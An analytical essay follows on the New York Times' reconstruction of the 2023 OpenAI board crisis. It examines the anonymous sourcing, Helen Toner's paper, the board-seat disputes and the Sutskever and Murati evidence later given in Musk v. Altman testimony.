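# The New York Times reconstruction of the 2023 OpenAI board crisis, by Tripp Mickle and colleagues

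## The firing, the reporters and their sources

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board of directors fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back. The directors did not explain what he had not been candid about. Reporters at The New York Times, including Tripp Mickle, tried to find out and published what they learned in three articles between November 2023 and March 2024, drawing mostly on unnamed sources.

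The board could fire Altman without consulting investors because it was the board of a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 to build safe AI that benefited humanity. They planned to fund it with donations, but within a few years they saw that donations would not cover the computing bill. After Musk left in 2018, they set up the subsidiary, leaving the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary and later promised much more, bringing the total to $13 billion by late 2023. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported that OpenAI stated on its website that each director's fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put someone else's interests first, was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

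On a video call a few hours after the firing, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, disagreed about what this duty required. Kwon told the directors that they were violating their responsibilities by endangering the company's future. Toner answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Her answer would be strange in most boardrooms, but it was a defensible reading of OpenAI's rules. Few of the staff seem to have agreed with her, judging by what they did next.

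Six people sat on the board that November. Altman, Sutskever (the chief scientist) and Greg Brockman (the president and chairman of the board) were OpenAI founders who worked at the company. The three independent directors, who did not work there, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute; and Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had nine directors earlier in the year, but three left and the rest could not agree on successors. With six directors, four votes made a majority, so the independent directors needed only one of the founders to join them, and Sutskever did.

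### The five days

On Thursday 16 November the four of them voted, one by one, on a 15-minute video call. Mickle, Metz and colleagues (2023), who give the fullest of the three accounts of the week, wrote that the directors moved in secret because they feared Altman would rally his network against them if he found out. Around noon the next day Altman, in a Las Vegas hotel, joined what he expected to be a video call with Sutskever and found the independent directors there as well. Sutskever read him a statement. Brockman, whom the four had kept out of the meeting, posted his own account on X under his own name that night. Fortune (2023) reported his account, in which Sutskever broke the news to Altman on a noon call and Brockman learned on a separate call soon afterwards that he too had lost his board seat. Brockman quit the company the same day.

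The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. That afternoon about 15 executives demanded details from the directors. The directors said that Altman had lied to the board and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Over the weekend Altman's supporters set up laptops in his kitchen and lobbied for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could not stay on as interim chief. Altman and the independent directors haggled over who should sit on a new board. They had not agreed by Sunday evening, when the directors turned to Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the next interim chief. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman and invited other OpenAI employees to follow.

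By Monday morning, 20 November, more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might do that unless the board resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article written during the crisis, put the share above 95 percent by mid-afternoon. Sutskever signed too, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an independent investigation of his leadership and dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

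### The three articles

The Times published the November article, "Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding", on the day of the deal. Cade Metz, Mickle and Mike Isaac wrote the article, which is about 1,200 words long. Their main evidence was an email in which Altman complained to colleagues about a research paper that Toner had co-written. They also reported that the board was deadlocked over its empty seats, and that Sutskever, shortly before he sided against Altman, had discussed with other senior leaders whether to remove Toner. Three people told them that in 2021, researchers who then left to form the rival company Anthropic had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out. Anthropic denied that there had been any attempt to "oust" him.

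"Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence", by Mickle, Metz, Isaac and Karen Weise, followed on 9 December and runs to about 2,800 words. It reported the secret vote, the directors' suspicion that Altman was withholding his plans for a chip venture in the Middle East, and Sutskever's resentment when Altman promoted another researcher to the same level. It was also the first Times article to report that Altman had allegedly told directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false". A company spokeswoman said Altman remembered the conversations quite differently.

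Isaac (2024) announced the March article on X with a link dated 7 March 2024, days before OpenAI was due to name a new board and close its investigation. "Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster" lists Isaac as lead author, according to Gwern, who keeps a long online bibliography of OpenAI coverage. The executive was Murati, who had brought concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the firing. Until the article appeared, the public had known her mainly as the interim chief who had come to support Altman.

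Of the four reporters, only Metz wrote mainly about AI, along with robotics and driverless cars. Isaac covered Facebook and Silicon Valley, Weise covered Amazon and Microsoft from Seattle, and Mickle covered Apple and Silicon Valley. *How NYT's Mickle approaches the Apple beat* (Roush, 2024) excerpts an interview in which Mickle described his beat as Apple and now Nvidia, with an occasional story on the business of AI. The reporters' backgrounds may partly explain why the December article is strong on phone calls, deadlines and who was at whose home, but comparatively thin on what the directors thought could go wrong with the technology.

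### Who was talking

Metz and colleagues attribute two of their claims, about Sutskever's change of sides and the deadlock over vacancies, to "two people familiar with the board's deliberations". This suggests that at least two people gave the reporters the information, and that the reporters thought them well placed to know. Only four directors took part in the decision to fire Altman, so the two sources were among those directors, advised them, or heard about the deliberations secondhand, and they may not have been present. Readers can't tell whether the two knew the information independently or one heard it from the other. They also can't tell which side the sources were on, which matters a good deal when the subject is a feud.

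The November article describes some of its other sources more firmly. It cites "three people who were on the call" for the clash between Kwon and Toner, and "a person involved in the conversations" for the talk of removing Toner. The second phrase implies first-hand knowledge, but from only one person. The best evidence in the article is Altman's email, because the reporters saw it themselves. It establishes what Altman told his colleagues about his meeting with Toner, but it is only one participant's version of the meeting itself. It is also unclear why someone showed the email to the Times. A critic of Altman could offer it as proof that he punished a director for her research, and a friend of his could offer it as proof that she had harmed the company.

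The December article cites interviews with more than 25 people with knowledge of the events, but that number covers the whole story, so readers cannot tell from it how many people support any one scene. The article gives separate counts for some claims. Three people described the directors' worry about the chip venture. Two said that Sutskever had told directors he might quit, though his lawyer called it "categorically false" that he had threatened to. The article gives no number for the allegation about McCauley, probably its most damaging, and attributes it only to "people with knowledge of the conversations".

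Other passages have no attribution, but readers can infer something about the source from the content. "Instantly, Mr. Altman knew something was wrong" describes a state of mind, so the account must have started with Altman, whoever passed it on. Likewise, the account of what D'Angelo realized after a frightened employee woke him by phone at 4:30 in the morning must have started with D'Angelo. The article ends with text messages between Altman and the investor Ron Conway, which one of them must have shown to somebody. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the reporters had help from people close to both Altman and the board. The quoted speech also calls for some caution. In November the reporters paraphrased Toner's remark about the destruction of the company, but in December they put it in quotation marks. Unless someone recorded the call, the quotation depends on listeners' memories.

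The directors were the only people who could explain the firing, and they had the most reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said publicly about it, but they were being harshly criticized in public, which gave them a strong motive to talk privately. D'Angelo also had to be discreet because he stayed on the board and had to work with Altman. Altman's friends were under no such advice, and they wanted his name cleared. When Conway pressed Altman to put a stop to the speculation, Altman answered that he was working with the board: "They really want silence but i think important to address soon". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), published the day before the December article, he and the board had been jockeying in private over what to say publicly and when.

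Murati answered the March article by claiming that the Times had relied on former board members who wanted to make her a scapegoat and save face, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). She may have been right about who the sources were, but she still worked for Altman when she wrote that and had her own reasons to distance herself from the firing.

### Reception and the copyright suit

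In a November 2023 blog post that reused the article's headline, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison called the article the first reporting he had seen to offer "a glimmer of an explanation" for the firing. Al-Sibai retold the feud for the website Futurism in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, and noted that the account came from multiple unnamed insiders. The Columbia Journalism Review described the infighting alongside a rival theory, that Altman was removed because of a technical advance at OpenAI or his secrecy about one, and added that a number of sources had since cast doubt on that theory.

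The December article added less about why the board fired Altman. More than half of it covers what happened after the firing, and the part about causes returns to the same email and vacant board seats. The November account persisted, and in March 2024 The Decoder still summarized the common understanding as that the board had acted alone, largely over Toner's paper.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over the use of its content to develop AI services, Bergen (2023) reported in *New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft*. CJR's *OpenAI and Microsoft respond to the Times* (2024) summarized the complaint as alleging that OpenAI had trained chatbots on millions of Times articles and that those chatbots now competed with the paper as a source of information. The suit came 18 days after the December article and ten weeks before the March article, so only the March article appeared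 during the litigation. That is a reason to want outside confirmation of the March article. Murati supplied some in the same reply in which she attacked the sources, confirming that she had given the board feedback on Altman when it asked.

### The records that came later

The reporters worked without most of the evidence that now exists. The law firm WilmerHale finished its inquiry into the firing in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary. In a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner blamed the firing on a pattern of dishonesty by Altman and disputed that a technological advance had frightened the board. The reporters also lacked Sutskever's memo, a 52-page document on Altman's conduct that he sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023, and the sworn testimony that the main witnesses gave in 2025 and 2026 in Musk v. Altman.

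In that lawsuit, Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, in the words of OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The firing came up because the case involved Altman's trustworthiness. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit for suing was three years. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026), which also noted that the jury had not ruled on the merits of the complaint. The verdict therefore contains no finding on whether Altman had been honest with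 his board.

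## Helen Toner's paper and the contest over board seats

In October 2023, a few weeks before the firing, Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown institute where Toner worked. It explains to policymakers how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise about AI, and most of it has nothing to do with OpenAI.

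The paper is about costly signals, which CSET's summary defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. Anyone can promise to be careful with AI, so a promise is stronger evidence if breaking it would hurt the sender. The paper sorts the costs into four kinds. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to drop. It sinks costs when it pays at the start, such as for testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing checks on AI systems. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back, as a company might after investing in models that are easier to interpret.

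Two of the three case studies cover military AI and democracies' efforts to signal their commitment to human rights. The third, on companies that build large language models, discusses OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks. Imbrie and colleagues wrote that researchers had received the card well, but that it had done less to convince everyone else of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They acknowledged that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview" and that customers were already using its underlying model, which was presumably why the company had not published such detailed safety tests for it. But ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.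 Imbrie and colleagues thought this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They added that OpenAI had drawn criticism over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The paper's example of a signal that had worked was Anthropic, which gave up revenue by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and argues that it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible by showing that the company wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

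In context, it was mostly OpenAI's competitors that cut corners, and the passage does not accuse OpenAI of releasing a dangerous product. But it does compare OpenAI, which Toner helped govern, unfavorably with another company. Altman's annoyance is understandable, but the passage seems weak grounds for removing a director, particularly one whose duty was to humanity and not to the company's investors.

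### Altman's complaint

The two 2023 articles differ on how Altman raised the matter. Metz and colleagues wrote in November that he "met with" Toner, while Mickle and colleagues wrote in December that he called her and said the paper "could cause problems". These may well be the same conversation. In both versions she defended the paper as academic work. Only the December article reports that she offered to write an apology to the board and that Altman accepted. He then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that he did not feel the two of them were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

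The apology matters more than its one line in the December article suggests. Readers of the November article would have thought that Toner had stood her ground. According to the later account, she had offered to make amends, and Altman had agreed before he wrote to the executives. He could have accepted the apology and still thought that she underestimated the harm, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But "reprimanded" is an odd word for him to have chosen, because the board supervised him and he had no authority to discipline its members.

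Altman's email also said that the paper was dangerous to the company at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. The worry was plausible, because copyright was among the problems the paper listed, and an official could easily have taken a director's words for inside knowledge. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. This was close to the paper's own warning that audiences also draw conclusions from unintended signals.

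Near the top of the November article, Metz and colleagues wrote that Altman "made a move to push out" Toner, but the only evidence they gave further down was that senior leaders had discussed removing her. Sutskever confirmed his part in those discussions at his deposition for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025. He called Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" and said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He remembered that it had praised Anthropic but not what it had criticized. He had discussed Toner's departure with at least Altman, and had supported it "at least at one point". Brockman testified that he too had supported removing her but gave no reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* (2026). The account of these discussions, which rested on a single unnamed source in 2023, now has two named witnesses, both of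 whom were on the board at the time.

### What Altman said about McCauley

If the three founders on the board all wanted Toner out, they were probably still one vote short, so the views of McCauley and D'Angelo would have mattered. Mickle and colleagues report that Altman told other directors on calls that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and the need for another vote would explain why. McCauley denied wanting this. An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations differently, which leaves open what he did remember. He may have recalled McCauley criticizing Toner in terms that he took as support for removing her, or he may have denied mentioning McCauley at all.

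Charles Duhigg had published a version of the story in The New Yorker about a week before the Times did, in an article on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In his account, Altman approached directors individually about replacing Toner, and when they discussed these conversations with each other, some felt that he had misrepresented them as being in favour. Duhigg did not name McCauley. He also got something closer to an admission than the Times did. A person familiar with Altman's perspective said that Altman acknowledged being "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

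Toner made the charge under her own name in May 2024, when she said on the TED AI Show podcast that after the paper came out, Altman had started lying to other directors to push her off the board. She added that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. In 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal identified Sutskever as the director to whom Altman made the claim about McCauley.

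McCauley has now given a very short sworn account. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published excerpts from the depositions that the court had unsealed before the trial. A lawyer took McCauley through a list of incidents behind the firing and asked whether one of them was Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board". She answered "Yes". The description was the lawyer's, and in that exchange she did not say what she had told Altman or whom he had called. She is the best witness to what she did not say, but a weaker one to what Altman told other people, because she was not on those calls.

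Sutskever could settle that point if Hagey is right about him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he and Altman had said to each other about Toner leaving, he said he didn't remember the specifics.

Altman does not seem to have addressed the calls under oath, at least in testimony the press has reported. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he knew McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman said he did "not hear" her testimony, Futurism reported. His account of the calls still consists of the spokesperson's sentence and the remark to Duhigg, both from December 2023.

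The five accounts agree well, but they are not independent. Most of them probably come from the same few directors, all of whom voted to fire Altman and have had to defend that vote ever since. Toner, one of those directors, said in her deposition that he had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths", as The Ringer (2026) reported, but this is her opinion of his character. Still, McCauley's denial has not changed since 2023, she has repeated its substance under oath, and nobody has come forward to say that she did want Toner gone. Altman likely overstated McCauley's position. Whether he did so knowingly is less certain, and will probably remain so without his testimony or a record of the calls.

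### The empty seats

The directors had been arguing about the board's membership for months before the paper came out. Three directors had left in 2023. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had also co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left after Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, WIRED reported. The third was Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. Metz and colleagues wrote that the remaining directors vetted four candidates for one of the seats but could not agree on any, and that the stalemate further divided Altman and Brockman from other directors.

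That account leaves out what the two sides wanted, which Toner explained in her deposition. According to Heath, the board had considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. They may be the four candidates in the November article, though neither Heath nor the Times made that connection. Toner testified that Altman generally put forward people with "more of a commercial startup background". She agreed with the lawyer that Altman had been dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. McCauley testified that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns".

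Altman would presumably describe the same months differently. He could say that the independent directors were trying to add a fourth vote for their own outlook, and he would have a point, because founders and outsiders were evenly matched and the next appointment could decide who controlled the company. The independent directors were also declining to agree to his candidates, so "foot-dragging" is a loaded term for his declining to agree to theirs.

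One of Altman's suggestions, Bret Taylor, joined the board anyway. Mickle and colleagues reported that during the crisis the board encouraged Taylor's addition and that he "quickly won everyone's approval". McCauley, however, testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make decisions without favoring Altman. She said Altman had proposed him months before, and that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him. She may have accepted him in November because the directors were running out of alternatives.

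The depositions also describe two episodes that neither of the 2023 articles mentions. In one, Altman proposed personally contributing several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. Toner said that Altman dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. She took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

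The other episode was an attempt to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a chatbot product, Poe, that ran on models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner testified that the email surprised her because the directors had already agreed to rule out only close involvement with a company that trained its own frontier models, and Quora did not train any. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. She persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and later learned that Altman had either not done so or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of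 a director who had become more active.

Brockman's account at the trial was simpler. He said he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least his partial recusal, because Quora had launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. That is a respectable reason, whatever the board had agreed about training models, but the episode must have affected how the independent directors saw the quarrel over the paper. For the second time in about six months, Altman and Brockman favoured removing one of the three of them. If Toner had left without being replaced, the founders would have outnumbered the independent directors three to two.

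### Sutskever's change of sides

Of those three founders, Altman could not count on Sutskever. Metz and colleagues wrote that shortly after the discussions about removing Toner, Sutskever "did the unexpected" and sided with the directors who wanted Altman out. Their account reads as though the other directors had a plan and he suddenly joined it.

His own testimony is hard to reconcile with that. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about a line in Hagey's article saying that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow Altman to be replaced. He confirmed this and said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The moment came after what he called "a sequence of rapid departures". He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before.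 He gave the same account at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone since at least November 2022, before the three directors left and long before Toner's paper. His reason therefore cannot have been the paper or the promotion of another researcher in October 2023, which the December article presents as a grievance of his. He may not have joined the effort late, either. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to the live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The November article treats the vacancies as one more thing for the directors to bicker about, but they gave Sutskever the chance to have Altman fired, which lasted as long as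 the board failed to fill them.

The December article is closer to this, with Sutskever and the independent directors "whispering behind his back for months". But if Sutskever was waiting for a board less friendly to Altman, it is unclear why he supported removing Toner, whose vote he would need. He may have been hiding his intentions. He testified that he kept his memo on Altman's conduct from Altman because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions "disappear", and the same fear might have led him to feign agreement when Altman complained about a director. Or he may have disliked the paper and not yet believed that the firing would happen. The second explanation seems more likely, because he still called the paper strange two years later, when he no longer had anything to hide from Altman. He could also have wanted Altman gone for a year without having decided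 to act. His switch probably surprised Altman, who had recently discussed Toner's removal with him and found him supportive.

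## The charge of dishonesty and the executives behind it

Sutskever said he wanted Altman gone because Altman lied. Metz and colleagues reported part of this in November 2023, when they wrote that Sutskever thought Altman "was not always being honest when talking with the board". They gave no example of a lie, so their article added little to the board's announcement that Altman was "not consistently candid".

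### The grievances of 2023

Mickle and colleagues added in December that Altman had met investors in the Middle East that September to discuss an AI chip project, and that the directors were concerned he was not sharing all his plans with them. Sutskever believed that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to OpenAI's executives. Other employees had complained to the board about Altman's behavior, but the reporters did not identify them or describe the complaints.

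Of these grievances, only the chip talks bear directly on whether Altman was candid with the board, and the worry was that he had left things out. A chief executive need not report every meeting with investors, and the reporters did not establish what Altman had told the directors or what he had omitted. In 2024, when Toner gave examples of Altman's dishonesty, she did not mention the chip talks. Bad-mouthing the board would have been disloyal, but not a lie. The only specific false statement the December article attributes to Altman is that McCauley wanted Toner gone. On the day of the firing, Nadella asked D'Angelo whether there was anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the directors had simply fallen out with their chief executive.

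The promotion seemed to have even less to do with honesty. In October 2023 Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and Sutskever saw it as a slight. Two people said that Sutskever told directors he might quit, and that they took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim "categorically false". Both accounts could be true if Sutskever only mentioned the possibility of quitting and the directors took it as a threat.

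The researcher was probably Jakub Pachocki, who had helped oversee GPT-4, according to the Deccan Herald. In a section of his memo on an episode involving Pachocki, Sutskever complained that Altman had lied. When a lawyer at Sutskever's deposition asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Sutskever may have been both slighted and misled, but the December article reported only the slight.

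The November article also cited three people who said Anthropic's founders had tried to get the board to remove Altman in 2021. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the founders had left on agreed terms after "reasonably amicable" negotiations, and the company denied any attempt to oust Altman. If the three people's account is true, a separate group of colleagues had lost confidence in him two years before the 2023 crisis.

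Sutskever's memo describes a different demand. He wrote that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting this. He testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. Amodei's group may have tried to remove both men at different times, or an attempt to remove Brockman may have turned into an attempt to remove Altman as people retold it. The three unnamed sources are not enough to settle this, given Anthropic's flat denial.

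### Murati's part

The March article shifted attention from the directors to the executives who had complained to them. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had shared her concerns with the board. She described him as getting colleagues to support his decisions and undermining those who challenged him or took too long to decide. Sutskever had raised similar concerns, and directors feared that the company would lose talent if both left. In the December article, the directors had faced losing only Sutskever.

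Murati's denial conceded that the board had asked her about Altman and that she had told the directors what she had already told him. She called her relationship with him "strong and productive" and said that clear feedback was part of it. She said she had never supported the firing and had "fought the actions aggressively". She was disputing the suggestion that she had wanted Altman fired, but even if her account was true, the directors could still have relied heavily on what she told them. The Times's version persisted despite her denial. When she left OpenAI in September 2024, Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) cited the newspaper's report that she had played a "pivotal role".

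### Toner's examples

Two months after the March article, Toner became the first director to describe the firing in detail under her own name, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. One of her examples, that he misinformed the board about safety processes, is part of the dispute over safety. Another was his campaign to remove her, but she thought the press had "way overplayed" her paper, since the directors were already considering firing him by then. This fits poorly with the November article, whose main evidence was Altman's email about the paper.

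Toner also said the board learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman did not deny it. His answer appears in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that goes through her claims one at a time. He said that ChatGPT was a low-key research release, that its underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. Few people at OpenAI seem to have expected ChatGPT to become so popular. In a staff betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000.

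This is a fair defense, and nobody has produced a rule that Altman broke by not telling the directors. But Toner was not the only director who minded. Zilis, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. Still, her account suggests that Toner did not think up the complaint after the firing.

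Her next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in AI companies. Altman legally owned it, and Toner said he had not told the board so while "constantly" claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. The company had already said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it. In public, Altman had usually made the narrower claim that he had no equity in OpenAI, as he told a Senate hearing. What he told the directors in private is unknown. OpenAI's explanation addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not why, on Toner's account, the directors had to find out about the fund some other way.

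In the most serious part of the interview, Toner said that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and that he would not change. She did not name the executives, but they were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. Toner said they had since tried to minimize what they had told the board.

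OpenAI's reply cited the outside review and the staff's support for Altman but did not address the screenshots. Altman said separately that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. The staff's support was real, but Toner argued that some employees had feared retaliation if they opposed his return, while others wanted to save the company or the money they stood to make from a share sale. Sutskever, for example, signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, so his signature did not mean that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

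### Sutskever's memo

Much of this came from a memo by Sutskever. He testified in an October 2025 deposition that after he discussed Altman with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo and sent it using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He thought firing Altman was the appropriate response. He sent the directors a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

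He described the method as painting "a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". A section titled "Pitting People Against Each Other" lists conflicts including "Daniela versus Mira", which refers to Murati and Daniela Amodei, who also left for Anthropic. Another section is titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". A third alleges that Altman lied to Murati about what Kwon thought of a safety review. The memo also claims that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, pushed Altman out for similar behavior.

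Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, including one of text messages between Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her questioning on Sutskever's reliance on Murati. Sutskever conceded that he had heard the Y Combinator story from Murati, who was relating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He had not checked it with Lightcap. Murati was also his source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he had not checked that with Brockman. When Eddy asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

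Sutskever also had not spoken to Kwon about the remarks that the memo attributes to Kwon, or to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo attended meetings between Altman and Murati. The memo suggests that the directors talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

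Toner remembered several weeks of intensive discussion, and said the directors were very careful about whom they told. Both descriptions may be right, because the directors were careful to keep the plan secret. They feared that Altman would hear of it, and any executive they interviewed might have told him. That explains why they checked so little, but it also left them relying on a memo whose author had not verified important parts of it.

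These admissions weaken the memo as a set of findings more than they cast doubt on Sutskever's belief in it. He had experienced the Pachocki episode himself. At the trial in May 2026 he confirmed the charge of lying and said he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong financial reason not to hurt the company. But he had also founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, and had reason to justify his vote to remove Altman.

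### The witnesses in court

Because so much of the memo came from Murati, her evidence matters more than his. In a recorded deposition heard in court, she testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he had told her the truth about one safety review.

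The trial also produced a document that Murati had written long before anyone asked her for material against Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quoted from her list of complaints about his management, dated 30 September 2022. She had apparently shared it with him. She wrote that a permanent state of panic about projects, staff and goals was producing "chaos and churn". She also objected to constant pressure to change priorities, and asked him to bring concerns to her directly rather than let her hear about them from others. This may be the private memo in the March article. Either way, it supports her claim that she had criticized Altman directly.

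The quoted parts of the list, however, describe bad management and don't accuse Altman of lying. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. The directors saw the same complaints very differently. They had announced that Altman was not candid with *them*, while most of the known material from Murati concerns how he treated his executives. Toner answered, in effect, that a board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows about the company. If he told his own executives contradictory things, the directors had less reason to believe what he told them. That is a sensible inference but not direct evidence, and Murati did not think it justified firing him.

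Her conduct during the crisis was harder to interpret. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him the directors were convinced of their decision and she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Her name was first on the employees' letter.

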